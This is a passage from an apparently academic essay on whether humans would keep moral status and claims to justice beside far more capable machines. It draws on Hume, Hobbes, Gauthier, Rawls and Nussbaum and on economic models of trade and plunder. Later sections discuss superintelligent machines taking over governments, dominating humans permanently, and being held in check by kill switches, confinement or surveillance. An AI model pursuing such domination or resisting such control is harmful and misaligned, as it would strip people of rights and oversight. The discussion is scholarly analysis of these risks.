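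Agar prefers the explanation based on rank, because we seem to let higher beings benefit from the sacrifice of lower ones. We feed carrots to rabbits, and we perform lethal experiments on rhesus monkeys to find treatments for people. Post-persons descended from us might find us ideal subjects for similar experiments. They probably wouldn't compensate us, just as no doctor would put a monkey ahead of a human patient on a waiting list for a Parkinson's treatment that monkeys had suffered to develop. Agar concludes that post-persons would be "especially morally needy beings" and that we have no obligation to create anyone with such needs.

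The examples of carrots and monkeys fit the other explanation just as well. Neither can reason as persons do, so on that account they never had the protection. As far as we know, no reasoning being has ever met its moral superior, so we have no case that would show which explanation is right. The explanation based on rank also has the odd consequence that you could lose your right not to be killed for research because of something done in a laboratory on the other side of the world, even though nothing about you had changed. If we reject this explanation, the harm that Agar fears is limited to rare emergencies.

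Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, accepts that post-persons are possible but doesn't think Agar has shown that creating them would be wrong. Agar infers how we would fare alongside post-persons from how monkeys have fared alongside us, but people often mistreat monkeys, and Agar's post-persons never mistreat anyone. A fairer comparison would be with how monkeys would have fared if people had always treated them as morality requires. Perhaps they would have been no worse off than in a world without people.

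Douglas thinks that even if we did end up worse off, the value of the post-persons' own lives might outweigh our loss. He imagines a godlike observer deciding whether to add people to a world that contains only animals. All the animals would have worse lives as a result, but many of the people would have rich and fulfilling ones, and it isn't clear that the observer should refuse. If ordinary people could become post-persons, they would benefit too.

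But the observer in this example is not one of the animals, whereas we would be deciding about our own future. Ingmar Persson accused Agar of being biased in favour of ordinary persons. Agar replied that justice gives priority to the worst off, who would probably be us. This reply is reasonable, but it relies on a theory of justice that many of his opponents reject. Michael Hauskeller goes further than Douglas. He denies that we have enough reason to expect enhanced people to have a higher status, and he also denies that it would be wrong to create them if they did.

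Post-persons might also behave worse than Agar assumes. Clarke and Savulescu think that, other things being equal, beings with better moral reasoning would be more likely to treat us well. Sparrow is less hopeful, and he thinks how post-persons would actually treat us matters more than how they would be justified in treating us. People treat animals far worse than animals' lower status would permit, and they abuse great apes that have as good a claim to personhood as many humans. The people who do this generally know the arguments against it, so better moral reasoning might not be enough to make post-persons treat us well.

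### Schwitzgebel's three routes

The debate about post-persons is mostly about reasoning, but other things might also give a being higher moral status than ours. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel considers three possibilities in his essay *Superhuman Moral Standing*.

A being might matter more than humans because it has much more of something that already matters, such as pleasure, rationality or the ability to flourish in friendship and creative work. Schwitzgebel objects that we don't give extra consideration to moody people because they feel more joy and suffering, or to people who are more rational or creative. If everyone above a "good enough" level is equal, then a superhuman would be our equal too. Schwitzgebel sees two ways around this. The difference might be so great that it amounts to a difference in kind, or the being might have equal status but deserve more in practice because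 its interests are larger.

A being might instead have a capacity that we lack entirely and can't conceive of. A sea turtle can feel pleasure and pain but can't consider ethical norms. We can do both, and another being might be able to do a third thing that matters just as much. If several capacities contribute to moral status, there is no obvious reason to think that humans have all of them. Agar's induction supports this possibility best, but it would be of little use in practice, because we would have no way of checking a machine's claim to have such a capacity.

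Schwitzgebel's remaining route involves beings that are hard to count. He imagines a "fission-fusion monster" that can split into a hundred copies and later merge again. Suppose a lifeboat has five places left, and the monster splits into fifty just before the boat arrives. If every person has an equal claim to a place, the monster now has fifty claims and everyone else has one each, so equal status gives the others little protection.

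Shulman and Bostrom suggest that we could solve some of these problems without treating machines as inferior. If people could produce a baby every few minutes from garden waste, we would probably limit how many they could have. If people could duplicate themselves before an election, we might make each person share one vote with their copies. We could apply the same rules to machines. This works well for votes but not for suffering. If fifty copies were all in pain, it would be hard to justify counting their pain only once because they had chosen to split.

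### Utility monsters and super-beneficiaries

Robert Nozick introduced the *utility monster* in 1974 as an objection to utilitarianism, the theory that we should produce the greatest total wellbeing. The monster gains more from any sacrifice than the rest of us lose, so the theory seems to require that we all sacrifice ourselves to it. Derek Parfit replied that we can hardly imagine a single life millions of times better than the best human life, but we can easily imagine millions of good lives, which could have the same effect on the total.

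Shulman and Bostrom argue that digital minds could be better than us at producing wellbeing. Anyone with enough hardware could copy them quickly, and they might be very cheap to run. If the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would provide 120 months of life instead of one. Digital minds might also have more intense pleasures. Evolution had reason to make burning more painful than eating is pleasant, because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, whereas no single meal is so important. A designer could give digital minds pleasures as intense as our worst pains.

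Some of the possibilities are less convincing. A digital mind might want only that there be at least fourteen stars. That desire would be satisfied, but few people would say its life was going wonderfully. The arguments from copying and low running costs are much stronger, because they apply on almost any theory of what makes a life go well.

These minds would also cause difficulties for people who aren't utilitarians. Suppose a world government pays each of 8 billion people $10,000 a year, at a cost of $80 trillion. If 792 billion digital minds then qualify for the same payment and the budget stays fixed, everyone gets $100 a year. That might be plenty for a digital mind, but a person couldn't live on it. The government would have to limit the number of digital minds, treat them unequally or let people starve.

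### Dividing 1,000 units

Suppose one human and one machine have 1,000 units of resources to share. The human's wellbeing is ln(h), where h is the number of units the human gets, and the machine's is 1,000 × ln(m), where m is the number the machine gets. The natural logarithm, ln, rises more and more slowly, which reflects how extra resources help less when you already have a lot. Either of them has zero wellbeing with one unit and a life worse than nothing with less than one.

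If the human has h units and the machine has m, an extra unit adds about 1/h to the human's wellbeing or 1,000/m to the machine's. Total wellbeing is greatest when these two gains are equal, so the machine gets 1,000 times as many units as the human.

| Rule | Human's units | Machine's units | Human's wellbeing | Machine's wellbeing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest total | 1.0 | 999.0 | 0.0 | 6,906.8 | 6,906.8 |
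| Reserve 0.01% for the human | 0.1 | 999.9 | −2.3 | 6,907.7 | 6,905.4 |
| Reserve 1% for the human | 10 | 990 | 2.3 | 6,897.7 | 6,900.0 |
| Equal resources | 500 | 500 | 6.2 | 6,214.6 | 6,220.8 |
| Equal wellbeing | 999.0 | 1.0 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 13.8 |

The human and the machine have the same moral status in every row, so equal status alone doesn't tell us how to divide resources. If we want the greatest total well-being, the machine gets almost everything. If we want both to be equally well off, the human gets almost everything, because the machine needs only slightly more than one unit to do as well as the human. Super-beneficiaries are therefore a much greater threat to us under some principles than under others.

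Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of all resources and humans get 0.01%. They argue that, from a utilitarian view, this would be about 99.99% as good as giving the super-beneficiaries everything. It might also be at least 90% as good for humans as having everything themselves, because digital minds would make the world so rich.

In the example, the compromise reduces the total by just 0.02%. But 0.01% of 1,000 units is a tenth of a unit, which leaves the human worse off than under the rule that ignores fairness. Reserving 1% would be far better for the human and still reduce the total by only about 0.1%.

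Shulman and Bostrom imagine a much richer world. World output would have to grow 10,000-fold for 0.01% of it to equal all of today's output. That would take about 310 years at 3% annual growth, or 35 years at 30%. Until then, the compromise would leave humanity poorer than it is now, so we would need a larger share at first.

A strict utilitarian might also refuse the compromise. If the world's resources could support 10²⁰ good digital lives, humanity's 0.01% would prevent 10¹⁶ of them, over a million times the number of people alive today. But Shulman and Bostrom offer the compromise partly as a hedge for people who aren't sure which moral theory is right. For them it is very attractive, because it avoids the risk of losing almost everything that matters according to one theory or the other.

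### Can worth rest on something other than ability?

Even before we consider machines, there is a good reason to doubt that status depends on mental ability. Most people think that human beings with the most severe cognitive disabilities have the same status as everyone else. If they are our equals and we are the equals of supra-persons, then they are also the equals of supra-persons. McMahan observes that the gap in ability between them would be more than twice as wide as the one between us and the cleverest animals. This wouldn't be surprising if status had nothing to do with ability, but then we would need another explanation of why we rank above animals. (Some critics find comparisons between disabled people and animals unnecessary and offensive, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes.)

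Kant based dignity, which he distinguished from price, on rational agency. Rational agency is an ability, but it needn't come in degrees. Bader thinks dignity means being included among those who make and live under the moral law. If so, having dignity is like being on a jury. A brilliant juror may persuade the others, but she has only one vote, and the others keep theirs when she joins.

Dignity might still come in degrees if it were a kind of value, since some priceless things might be worth more than others. Agar suggests that we could keep Kant's conclusions for situations involving only ordinary persons and revise them when post-persons are present. But we would be just as capable of giving ourselves moral laws after the post-persons arrived, so a Kantian would need a new reason to accept the revision. The Kantian view protects us well against more capable beings, but it doesn't obviously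 protect infants or people with severe cognitive disabilities.

Another suggestion is that human beings matter because they are human. This would include everybody, but many philosophers reject it as *speciesism*, an unjustified preference for one's own species that they compare to racism. The British philosopher Bernard Williams denied that the two were alike. If someone explains a decision by saying "he's white", we can ask what that has to do with it. Williams thought that "it's a human being" does give us a reason. Savulescu replied that it seems like a reason to us because we are human, just as "he's white" seems like a reason to a white supremacist.

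McMahan imagines a chimpanzee that acquires the mind of a ten-year-old child, perhaps through gene editing. It would seem wrong to treat it as an ordinary chimpanzee just because of its species. Some philosophers therefore say that you have full moral status if you belong to any species whose normal adults can reason. This view isn't speciesist, and it includes human infants, but it leaves out the chimpanzee. It also doesn't explain why your status should depend on what other members of your species can do.

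Williams's view is more plausible as a claim about loyalty. Parents may save their own child from a fire before a stranger's, and they needn't believe that the stranger's child matters less. Perhaps human beings may favour one another in the same way. But machines would then have an equal right to favour other machines. The right would also have limits, since parents may not kill a stranger's child to get a heart for their own.

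Shulman and Bostrom note that governments already do more for their own citizens than for poorer foreigners, but warn that people have used similar reasoning to justify terrible oppression. They propose that if two beings have the same abilities and the same conscious experience, it shouldn't matter what they are made of or how they came to exist. A preference based on social ties might not always favor humans, because we may be closer to the machines we work with than to people on the other side of the world.

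The philosopher Thaddeus Metz argues that full moral status depends on being able to take part in communal relationships. On this view, a brilliant machine that couldn't do so wouldn't outrank us, and might not even be our equal. But the view still bases status on a capacity, and a machine could turn out to have more of it than we do.

Many religious people believe that human beings have a special worth because God made them in his image. In their view, God gives this worth to everyone equally, so it doesn't depend on how clever anyone is. A reader commented on Schwitzgebel's essay, "One cannot grade what is given." For people who accept it, this is probably the most secure basis for human equality, although it doesn't rule out higher beings, such as the angels Christians have traditionally believed in. It also can't settle the matter for people or machines that don't believe in God.

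### A machine that is not a subject

Wealth and ability don't give a machine any moral status unless it is a *subject*, meaning a being for which things can go well or badly. A trading program might own a trillion dollars and outthink every human, but if it weren't a subject, it would have no more moral status than a calculator. Deleting it might wrong its owner but not the program. In the example with 1,000 units, the program's wellbeing would be zero however much it received, so even a utilitarian would give everything to the human.

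Scholars disagree about whether any machine is conscious. Chesterman sees no evidence that today's AI systems are. Shulman and Bostrom assume that a suitably designed AI system could be, and in 2020 they thought it possible that digital minds already existed to a very limited extent. They also point out that some philosophers don't think moral status requires consciousness. On such a view, a machine that pursued its own goals might have moral status even if it felt nothing.

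We may therefore have to make decisions about machines without knowing their moral status. Clarke and Savulescu discuss a case in which we can rescue either a human being or an enhanced one who might have a higher status. They argue that we should save the enhanced one, because that is the right choice if its status is higher and isn't wrong if the two are equal. One could object that equals deserve an equal chance, so we should toss a coin unless we have good evidence that one of them matters more. Clarke and Savulescu's argument is much weaker for a machine that might not be a subject, because we might let a person die to save something that cannot be harmed.

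## Is anything owed to people who can neither resist nor contribute?

Even if human beings keep the moral status they have now, however able machines become, some philosophers would doubt that the machines could treat us unjustly. They think justice applies only among parties who can harm or help one another, and we could do neither if machines did all the work and controlled all the weapons. But someone can accept that the strong would have no motive to respect us and still think they would owe us something, though the two claims are easy to confuse.

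### Hume's powerless creatures

In the section "Of Justice" of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume imagined a rational species living among us that was so weak in body and mind that it could never resist us or make us feel its resentment. He thought the laws of humanity would bind us to treat these creatures gently, but that justice would not restrain us and they could have no rights or property against us. They would have to immediately give up whatever we wanted, and would keep their possessions only as long as we permitted it.

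If people were in the creatures' place, a family might live in a comfortable house for a century because the machines that owned everything else were kind. If the machines then wanted the site for a power station, Hume's view implies that they should move the family gently, perhaps to somewhere just as pleasant. But the family would have no right to stay, even if the machines had promised to leave them alone, because Hume counted keeping promises as part of justice. He used "justice" mainly for rules about property and agreements, so he wasn't putting the creatures outside morality altogether, and "gentle usage" presumably rules out torture.

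Hume believed that people adopt rules of justice because the rules are useful, and that the rules are useful only under certain conditions, which philosophers now call the *circumstances of justice*. If nature gave everyone more than they wanted, nobody would bother with property, just as nobody claims to own the air. At the other extreme, people in a shipwreck grab whatever will keep them afloat, no matter whose it was. Justice is useful between these extremes, where goods are scarce but work can produce more, and people favour themselves but can see the advantage of fair rules. The passage about the weak creatures adds another condition, that people be roughly equal in power.

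Great wealth would not remove the need for justice if machines kept finding new uses for land and energy, because both would stay scarce. People would then need property rights as much as ever, but they would lack the power that Hume thought made others respect those rights.

### Was Hume explaining justice or limiting it?

We can read the passage as an explanation of how the practice of justice arises. The strong don't need property rules to live safely beside the powerless, so no such rules develop. Someone can predict this and still think that the strong ought to do better. Hume's next paragraph gives this reading some support. He wrote that the superiority of Europeans over "barbarous Indians" had tempted the Europeans to imagine themselves in this position, and to throw off the restraints of justice and even of humanity. The phrase "tempted to imagine" suggests that he thought they were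 mistaken.

The other reading, that Hume was telling us whom justice covers, fits more of the text. He wrote about what we would be *bound* to do, and he claimed that making justice useless would "suspend its obligation upon mankind". The Europeans' mistake may have been only that they underestimated the Indians' power. Hume also noted that men everywhere had enough force to keep women in subjection. He explained women's share in the rights of society by a power they had, their skill in breaking up the men's alliance, rather than by a claim they would have had without it.

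If the second reading is right, Hume's argument has a gap. He based justice on its usefulness to the public, and called it useless in this case because "no inconvenience ever results" from our power over the creatures. But that power causes the creatures plenty of inconvenience, and secure possession of their homes would be very useful to them, so Hume must be leaving them out of the public whose good counts. The only ground he gives is that they can't retaliate, which makes us likely to ignore their interests but doesn't entitle us to. He also thought that humanity required us to be gentle with them. If we should care about their feelings, it's hard to see why we shouldn't care about the misery of never knowing whether they will keep their homes.

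Hume's account of how justice spreads is more persuasive. Families adopt rules because they need them, several families unite and extend the rules to one another, and separate societies do the same once they gain from dealing with each other. This process could presumably reverse if the dealings stopped being useful. In *Human Rights, Artificial Intelligence and Heideggerian Technoskepticism* (2019), the philosopher Mathias Risse describes how that might happen. Landowners needed tenants, and factory owners needed workers and customers, but people who own data and algorithms may need hardly anyone. Risse fears that everyone else's claims might then go unheeded, and he doubts that solidarity would help much in a world where some people already pay $70,000 for an albino dragonfish. Those claims could still be justified even if nobody heeded them.

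### Hobbes: what if the weakest can't kill the strongest?

Hobbes, whose definition of a man's worth as his price appeared at the start, based his political theory on the idea that people are equally dangerous to one another. In chapter 13 of *Leviathan* he observed that the weakest man is strong enough to kill the strongest, by plotting in secret or joining with others, so nobody can make himself safe by his own strength. Each person has reason to strike first in case his neighbour does, and life without government becomes a war of everyone against everyone. Since this is terrible for all of them, they have reason to give up some of their freedom if the others do too, and to set up a ruler who can enforce the peace. Until they do, Hobbes says, there is no common power and so no law, and without law nothing can be unjust.

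Plots and alliances would not threaten a machine that never slept, kept copies of itself in a thousand places and read everyone's messages. It would have no reason to make peace with us on terms we could accept, and since no common power would rule both sides, Hobbes would have to say that nothing it did to us was unjust. His second argument for equality works only if the stronger side needs peace. He wrote that even if nature made people unequal, those who think themselves equal will make peace only on equal terms, so everyone should treat them as equals.

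In *Of Common-Wealth*, the second part of *Leviathan*, Hobbes explained that men set up rulers by consent because none of them could win the right to rule by force. If there had been a man of "Power Irresistible", there would have been no reason for him not to rule by that power. Hobbes thought God's right to rule rested on omnipotence in the same way, not on any gratitude people owed him for creating them. So a Hobbesian could not easily argue that machines should spare us because we made them.

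Some of the argument would survive, because people would still have reason to keep the peace among themselves, and machines might have reason to keep it with one another. Risse (2018), in *Human Rights and Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that several superintelligences that weren't closely linked might fear each other enough to accept a shared authority. He thinks it unclear whether this would help humans. The machines could agree on how to treat each other without agreeing to anything that benefits humans.

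### Gauthier: a share for what you add

The philosopher David Gauthier used modern bargaining theory to develop this approach in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He tried to show that rational people who cared only about their own interests would accept moral rules, because cooperation benefits everyone who takes part. Such a theory is called *contractarian*.

In Gauthier's bargain, each party starts with what it would have without cooperating, and the parties divide only the gains from cooperation. A party can claim at most the gains that depend on its taking part, because the others would do better without it if it demanded more. Each then gives up the same fraction of its claim, so the parties share the gains in proportion to what they contribute.

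For example, suppose that two firms with machines would each make 60 units alone, and that Rosa, a farmer, would make 10. If the firms cooperate, they gain 100 extra units, and Rosa's skill adds another 100. There would be no gains without both firms, so each firm can claim all 200, while Rosa can claim the 100 she adds. The claims add up to 500, two and a half times the gains available, so everyone gets 40% of what they claimed. Then a machine learns Rosa's skill, and the firms can gain all 200 extra units without her.

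| | Each firm's claim | Rosa's claim | Each firm's gain | Rosa's gain | Each firm ends with | Rosa ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only Rosa has the skill | 200 | 100 | 80 | 40 | 140 | 50 |
| A machine has it too | 200 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 160 | 10 |

Total output is 330 in both cases, and Rosa's skills are the same. She gets nothing from cooperation in the second case because the firms would lose nothing by leaving her out.

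She does seem to keep her original 10. Gauthier added the condition that nobody may gain by making someone else worse off than if they had never dealt with each other, so the firms may not seize her farm. He defended the condition with a story about masters who offer to put away their whips if their slaves keep serving them willingly. The slaves accept, but once the whips are gone they have no reason to serve. Agreements that start from coercion don't last, so people who want willing cooperation should not begin by robbing each other.

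The firms don't want Rosa's cooperation, willing or not. Gauthier accepted that his condition would have no basis without some prospect of cooperation, and that animals and people with severe disabilities from birth fall outside a morality of this kind. If he is right about what self-interest recommends, the firms have no self-interested reason to leave Rosa her 10 units. He also held that a morality based on reason could not require them to.

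### Rawls: justice among those who cooperate

John Rawls tried to keep bargaining power from determining what is just. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971) he asked which principles people would choose behind a *veil of ignorance*, not knowing how rich or talented they would be. People who might turn out to be Rosa would be unlikely to agree to principles that gave her nothing. He also denied that dividing things according to what people can win by threats is a conception of justice at all.

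Rawls kept Hume's circumstances of justice, including a rough similarity of powers that stops any one person from dominating the rest. He also designed his principles for people who are fully cooperating members of society over a complete life, and the parties behind the veil of ignorance know they represent such people. If humans could no longer cooperate with machines, it isn't obvious that the principles would cover relations between the two.

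But Rawls meant more by cooperation than earning a living. He included accepting fair rules and keeping to them when others do. He held that anyone who has a sense of justice, or could develop one, is owed justice, and that includes infants. An unemployed person can respect other people's rights as well as anyone. If the machines are property, their owners and everyone else can still be fellow citizens in Rawls's sense, even if only the owners have anything to sell. If the machines act for themselves, much depends on whether they also have a sense of justice.

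Rawls was strict about people who choose not to work. He wrote that those who surf all day off Malibu must find a way to support themselves and can't expect public money. This doesn't settle what we owe people who would gladly work but whom no one will hire. He left the case of people whose disabilities prevent them from ever cooperating to a later stage of his theory, and wasn't sure he could extend it to them. He took it as obvious that we have duties to them, but was unsure how much those duties should weigh against other claims.

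A demand for reciprocity doesn't have to exclude people who can't meet it. *Justice as Fairness and Reciprocity* makes the duty to share fairly depend on reasonable assurance that those who are *able* to reciprocate will do so, because the point of sharing is to recognise one another as equals. On this view, you may stop sharing with a neighbour who could return your help and refuses to, but a paralysed neighbour's failure to return it doesn't excuse abandoning them.

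### Justice for people who have nothing to offer

In 1990, Allen Buchanan distinguished two ideas of justice. If justice is reciprocity, only people who can contribute to cooperation have a right to share in its benefits. If it is *subject-centred*, people have rights because of their own characteristics, such as having needs or being able to act on reasons, whether or not they are useful to anyone.

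Buchanan's best argument against reciprocity is that whether you can contribute depends on how other people have organised the work. A man who can't read may be a valuable farmhand but useless in an office. Schmidtz (2012), in *The Limits of Reciprocity*, quotes Buchanan's worry that a theory of reciprocity may leave us unable to ask whether the choice of framework was just, although the framework determines who counts as a contributor. The worry is acute if firms redesign all production to run at the speed of machines. Under reciprocity, the firms would owe nothing to the people they had made useless. Yet an employer who injured a worker's hands could hardly use her idleness as a reason not to support her.

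Schmidtz puts reciprocity at the core of a just society, but thinks that justice has several elements and no single principle covers them all. This seems sensible. People who can return a benefit often should, but it doesn't follow that we owe nothing to those who can't.

Brian Barry objected that theories of mutual advantage fail where we most need a theory of justice, when one side could get its way by force. In *Justice as Impartiality* (1995) he defended rules that nobody could reasonably reject if they wanted to reach agreement with others on fair terms. Rosa could reasonably reject a rule that let the firms take her farm, however little she could do to stop them. Barry had earlier applied a similar test to future generations. If we bury poison that will leak in 300 years, the victims can never punish us or offer us anything. Most people think we would still be wronging them.

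Barry's theory relies on the desire to act in ways we can justify to other people. Most humans have this desire to some degree, but a machine might not. Bernard Williams argued that we have a reason to do something only if it connects with something we already care about. If so, a machine that cared nothing for justification would have no reason to spare Rosa. We could still call what it did unjust, and people or other machines that cared about justification could consider that when deciding whether to help it.

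Martha Nussbaum uses disability to object to contract theories in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006). One of her examples is Sesha, the daughter of the philosopher Eva Kittay. Sesha has cerebral palsy and a severe intellectual disability, and will never hold a job or negotiate a contract. She is also affectionate and loves music. Nussbaum argues that contract theories confuse the people who make the rules with the people the rules are for. Those who draw up an agreement have to be able to negotiate, but this doesn't mean they may make rules only for each other's benefit.

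Nussbaum also points out that dependence is a normal part of life. Everyone begins as an infant, and many people need years of care when they are old. If machines did everything better than we do, all of us would be in something like Sesha's economic position for our whole lives. Anyone who thinks society owes Sesha a decent life regardless of what she produces already rejects the idea that people must earn one. Some critics worry that meeting the needs of everyone with severe disabilities could take unlimited resources. This should be less of a worry in a very rich world, where keeping every human in comfort might take a small fraction of what the machines produced.

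For a Kantian, the strength of the other party was never relevant. If you promise a dying man on a desert island that you will look after his children, his death and the absence of witnesses don't release you. Kant applied the same idea to states. In 1795 he wrote that no independent state, large or small, could become another's by inheritance, exchange, purchase or gift, because a state is a society of people and not a possession. (He could be a poor guide to his own principles, and ranked human races with white people at the top.)

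Risse gives a version of Kant's argument that would apply to any intelligent being. Things have value only because rational beings choose them, so if I value anything, I must also value my capacity to choose. Other rational beings have the same capacity, so I contradict myself if I trample on theirs to get what I want. If this argument works, a superintelligence might be a model of ethical behaviour. The doubtful step is the one from valuing my own capacity to valuing other people's, since a miser can value his own money without valuing mine. The Kantian replies that the capacity itself matters, whoever has it, but that is close to what the argument was supposed to prove.

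Hume thought that reason doesn't determine our goals. If he was right, a superintelligence could understand Kant perfectly and still have no goal except making paperclips. Risse considers the dispute between Hume and Kant unsettled, and we don't know what a much more intelligent being would conclude about it. So a Kantian can say with some confidence how a machine ought to treat us, but can't promise that it will treat us that way.

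### When power will not shift back

Contractarians have a good answer to many of these cases. The strong should bind themselves to protect the weak because they may one day be weak too. Parents have power over their children but may depend on them in old age. A ruling party that allows the opposition a fair trial may need one itself after losing the next election.

On this reasoning, restraint is a form of insurance. Suppose that a machine loses 1 unit a year by respecting people's rights, and that it would lose 1,000 units if people regained power and treated it as badly as it had treated them. Restraint is worthwhile if the chance of people regaining power is more than one in a thousand each year, provided that they would show restraint in return.

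But suppose the machine controls every factory and weapon, its lead grows every year, and the chance of a reversal is one in a billion. Restraint would then mean giving up 1 unit to save an average of a millionth of a unit a year. Even a larger chance might not help us, because the machine could respond by making a reversal impossible. *Varieties of Artificial Moral Agency and the New Control Problem* (Arvan 2022) warns that humans or machines might dominate the other side forever just to avoid being dominated themselves.

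The machine might also worry about meeting a stronger machine, which would give it a reason to support rules protecting machines like itself. But it could leave us out of those rules, just as it could answer Lincoln by allowing only beings below a certain level to be owned. A promise it made while it still needed us might protect us better. Gauthier argued that it is rational to become the kind of agent that keeps its agreements, because others can often recognize such agents and will deal only with them. But once the machine no longer wanted to deal with us, it might have reason to stop being that kind of agent.

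We could instead ask the machine what rule it would choose if it didn't know whether it would be a machine or a human. It would have good reason to choose one that protected both. But it does know, so this argument relies on its sense of fairness, not its self-interest.

If we can neither resist the machine nor contribute, a contractarian has to admit that it owes us nothing or base its duties on something other than mutual advantage. The first option implies that as masters got better at controlling their slaves, they would have less reason to bargain with them, and that once revolt was hopeless, slavery would no longer be unjust. Most people would sooner give up the theory than accept this. Mutual advantage explains a good deal about why powerful people follow rules of justice, but it is much less convincing as an explanation of why they should.

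### Arvan and Risse on living with stronger machines

Arvan thinks machines with a moral psychology like ours would plausibly be conscious persons with rights, and that they would also share our selfishness. Neither side would be entitled to rule the other, but either might try. If the machines were much more capable than us, they might take over our governments. If we kept control by building kill switches into them, we would probably abuse our power over them. The *New Control Problem*, as he calls it, is to ensure that neither side unjustly controls the other.

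Arvan argues that solving it would require Rawls's circumstances of justice, including similar needs and similar powers. Human history shows that these aren't sufficient for justice, but Arvan thinks they are probably necessary. He thinks tyrannies have tended to fall in the long run because no human being is vastly superior to all the others. Unlike Hume on the second reading, Arvan is describing what makes justice achievable, and he doesn't say that the weaker side would have no rights without these circumstances.

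He considers four ways to secure these conditions and finds problems with all of them:

- Implants could make humans and machines treat each other fairly, but most people would refuse them, and machines might have the same right to refuse.
- Developers could limit how intelligent the machines become or confine them, but it may be unjust to decide how capable another person is allowed to be.
- People could enhance their own abilities to keep up, which would probably start an arms race.
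- Humans could keep the machines under mass surveillance, but it is questionable whether anyone may do that to persons.

Arvan may be too pessimistic in treating similar powers as necessary. Adults have almost total power over babies, and most babies do fairly well. But parents usually love their children, and other adults can step in when they don't. A human among much stronger machines would need some substitute for both the parents' love and the protection of other adults.

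Risse wants to build the protection into the machines themselves. He notes that no other species has stood in our way for long, and that the best most animals could hope for was life as pets, livestock or zoo exhibits. We might not be able to keep intelligent machines subordinate in that way, so they would need to respect human rights even though they were clever and powerful enough to violate them, and they would need proper protection in return. Some might eventually come under the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In a commentary for the Harvard Kennedy School, Risse concedes that philosophers can't agree on what human rights rest on, and doesn't expect them to. He would still treat rights as firm limits where the harm would be severe and irreversible, and give priority to protecting humans until there is strong evidence that machines have competing claims.

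A machine built to care about human rights could treat us well without fearing us, so losing our power to resist or contribute would matter much less. Arvan's worry about controlling other persons applies here too, since he objects to programming machines so that they can't even complain about how we treat them. But giving a machine a concern for human rights needn't take away its ability to complain. Parents try to raise their children to respect other people, and we don't think this makes the children slaves.

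## When would a far stronger machine trade with people instead of taking from them?

A machine that cared nothing about human rights might still leave people their property if it gained more by trading with them than by robbing them. Kings, bandits and empires have often faced this choice, and economists have studied what makes them prefer trade or a moderate tax to plunder. The economists' reasoning applies to machines as long as people have something that a machine can't get more easily without them.

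### How outside options set the terms

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a solution to the problem of how two parties should divide what they can make together. In the simplest case, where a unit is worth the same to both, each gets its outside option plus half of the *surplus*, the amount by which their joint output exceeds the sum of their outside options. When a human bargains with a machine,

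human's share = d + ½ × (V − d − m)

where V is their joint output, d is the human's outside option and m is the machine's.

Suppose that Rosa, the farmer in the example of Gauthier's bargain, can make 100 units by working with a single machine.

| Situation | Rosa's outside option | Machine's outside option | Surplus | Rosa gets | Machine gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa has a farm of her own | 20 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 60 |
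| She has lost the farm | 0 | 40 | 60 | 30 | 70 |
| The machine has also learned most of her skill | 0 | 90 | 10 | 5 | 95 |
| The machine can also force her to work, at a cost of 4 | 0 | 96 | 4 | 2 | 98 |

Rosa gets 10 units less when she loses the farm, although the machine needs her as much as before. Her share falls by half a unit for each unit her outside option loses, and by the same amount for each unit the machine's outside option gains. In the last row, she gets 2 units only because guards cost something. If force were free, there would be no surplus to divide.

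Nash assumed that both sides would keep their agreement. A machine strong enough to ignore the courts could promise Rosa 30 units and then take them back, so we also need to know when it would be better off keeping its promise.

### Thompson's model

In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (2025), Henry Thompson (not the Thompson who commented on Restrepo's paper) imagines a superintelligence that wants zinc to make paperclips and gives no weight to human welfare. People own the zinc. He considers four cases, each intended to be worse for people than the last.

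At first, governments can still punish the machine. It would rather steal the zinc unpunished than buy it, but would rather pay the market price than steal and be punished, so it trades if it expects a penalty. People will impose one only if that costs them less than tolerating the theft. If a stolen shipment is worth $10 million and recovering it would cost $15 million, they will let it go, and a machine that foresees this will steal. Thompson compares this to how societies tolerate some crime because stopping all of it would cost too much. However, his example has only one theft, and a government that expected a hundred more might punish the first at a loss to deter the rest.

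Next, Thompson supposes that no government can punish the machine, but several equally strong machines each control a territory. People who lose everything to one machine can move some of their production to another's territory. This gives each machine a reason to *skim*, taking little enough that people stay. The protection fails if the machines collude or if none of them would take less than the others. It also works better for wealth that people can move, since a miner can take her skills across a border but not the mine.

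In the third case, one machine rules everywhere and people have nowhere to go. Thompson draws on the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a ruler who expects to keep a territory has reason to tax it moderately, because he will want to tax next year's harvest too. A machine that took all the zinc would leave people with little reason to produce more. Thompson adds that the ruling machine might even limit its own power, for instance by announcing a fixed tax rate, as some human rulers did to encourage investment.

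The machine doesn't trade in either of these cases. Thompson assumes that skimming or taxing always earns the machine more than paying would, so people can only hope that it will take less than everything.

### How patient the machine would have to be

The same condition determines whether the machine holds back when people can leave and when they can't. It has four terms:

- S is what the machine gets in the first year if it takes everything.
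- T is what it gets every year if it skims or taxes.
- s is what it gets in each later year if it took everything in the first, because people have left or have stopped producing much.
- δ is the machine's *discount factor*, the value it puts today on receiving one unit next year. It lies between 0 and 1, and a more patient machine has a higher δ.

Taxing forever is worth

T + δT + δ²T + … = T ÷ (1 − δ)

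and taking everything is worth

S + δs + δ²s + … = S + δs ÷ (1 − δ).

The machine does at least as well by taxing if the first amount is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives

T ≥ S − δS + δs

which rearranges to

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

The right side is the extra amount the machine gets this year by taking everything. The left side grows with the machine's patience and with the damage the theft does to its later income.

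| S | T | s | Lowest δ at which the machine taxes | Equivalent interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 5 | 0.74 | 36% |
| 100 | 2 | 1 | 0.99 | 1% |
| 100 | 2 | 50 | 1.96 (impossible) | none |

In the first row, the lowest δ is 70 ÷ 95, or about 0.74. A machine whose best alternative investment pays 36% a year would be just patient enough to tax people. In the second row, people produce so little that the machine can tax at most 2 units a year, and the lowest δ is 98 ÷ 99, or about 0.99. In that case, the machine will take everything if it can earn much more than 1% a year elsewhere.

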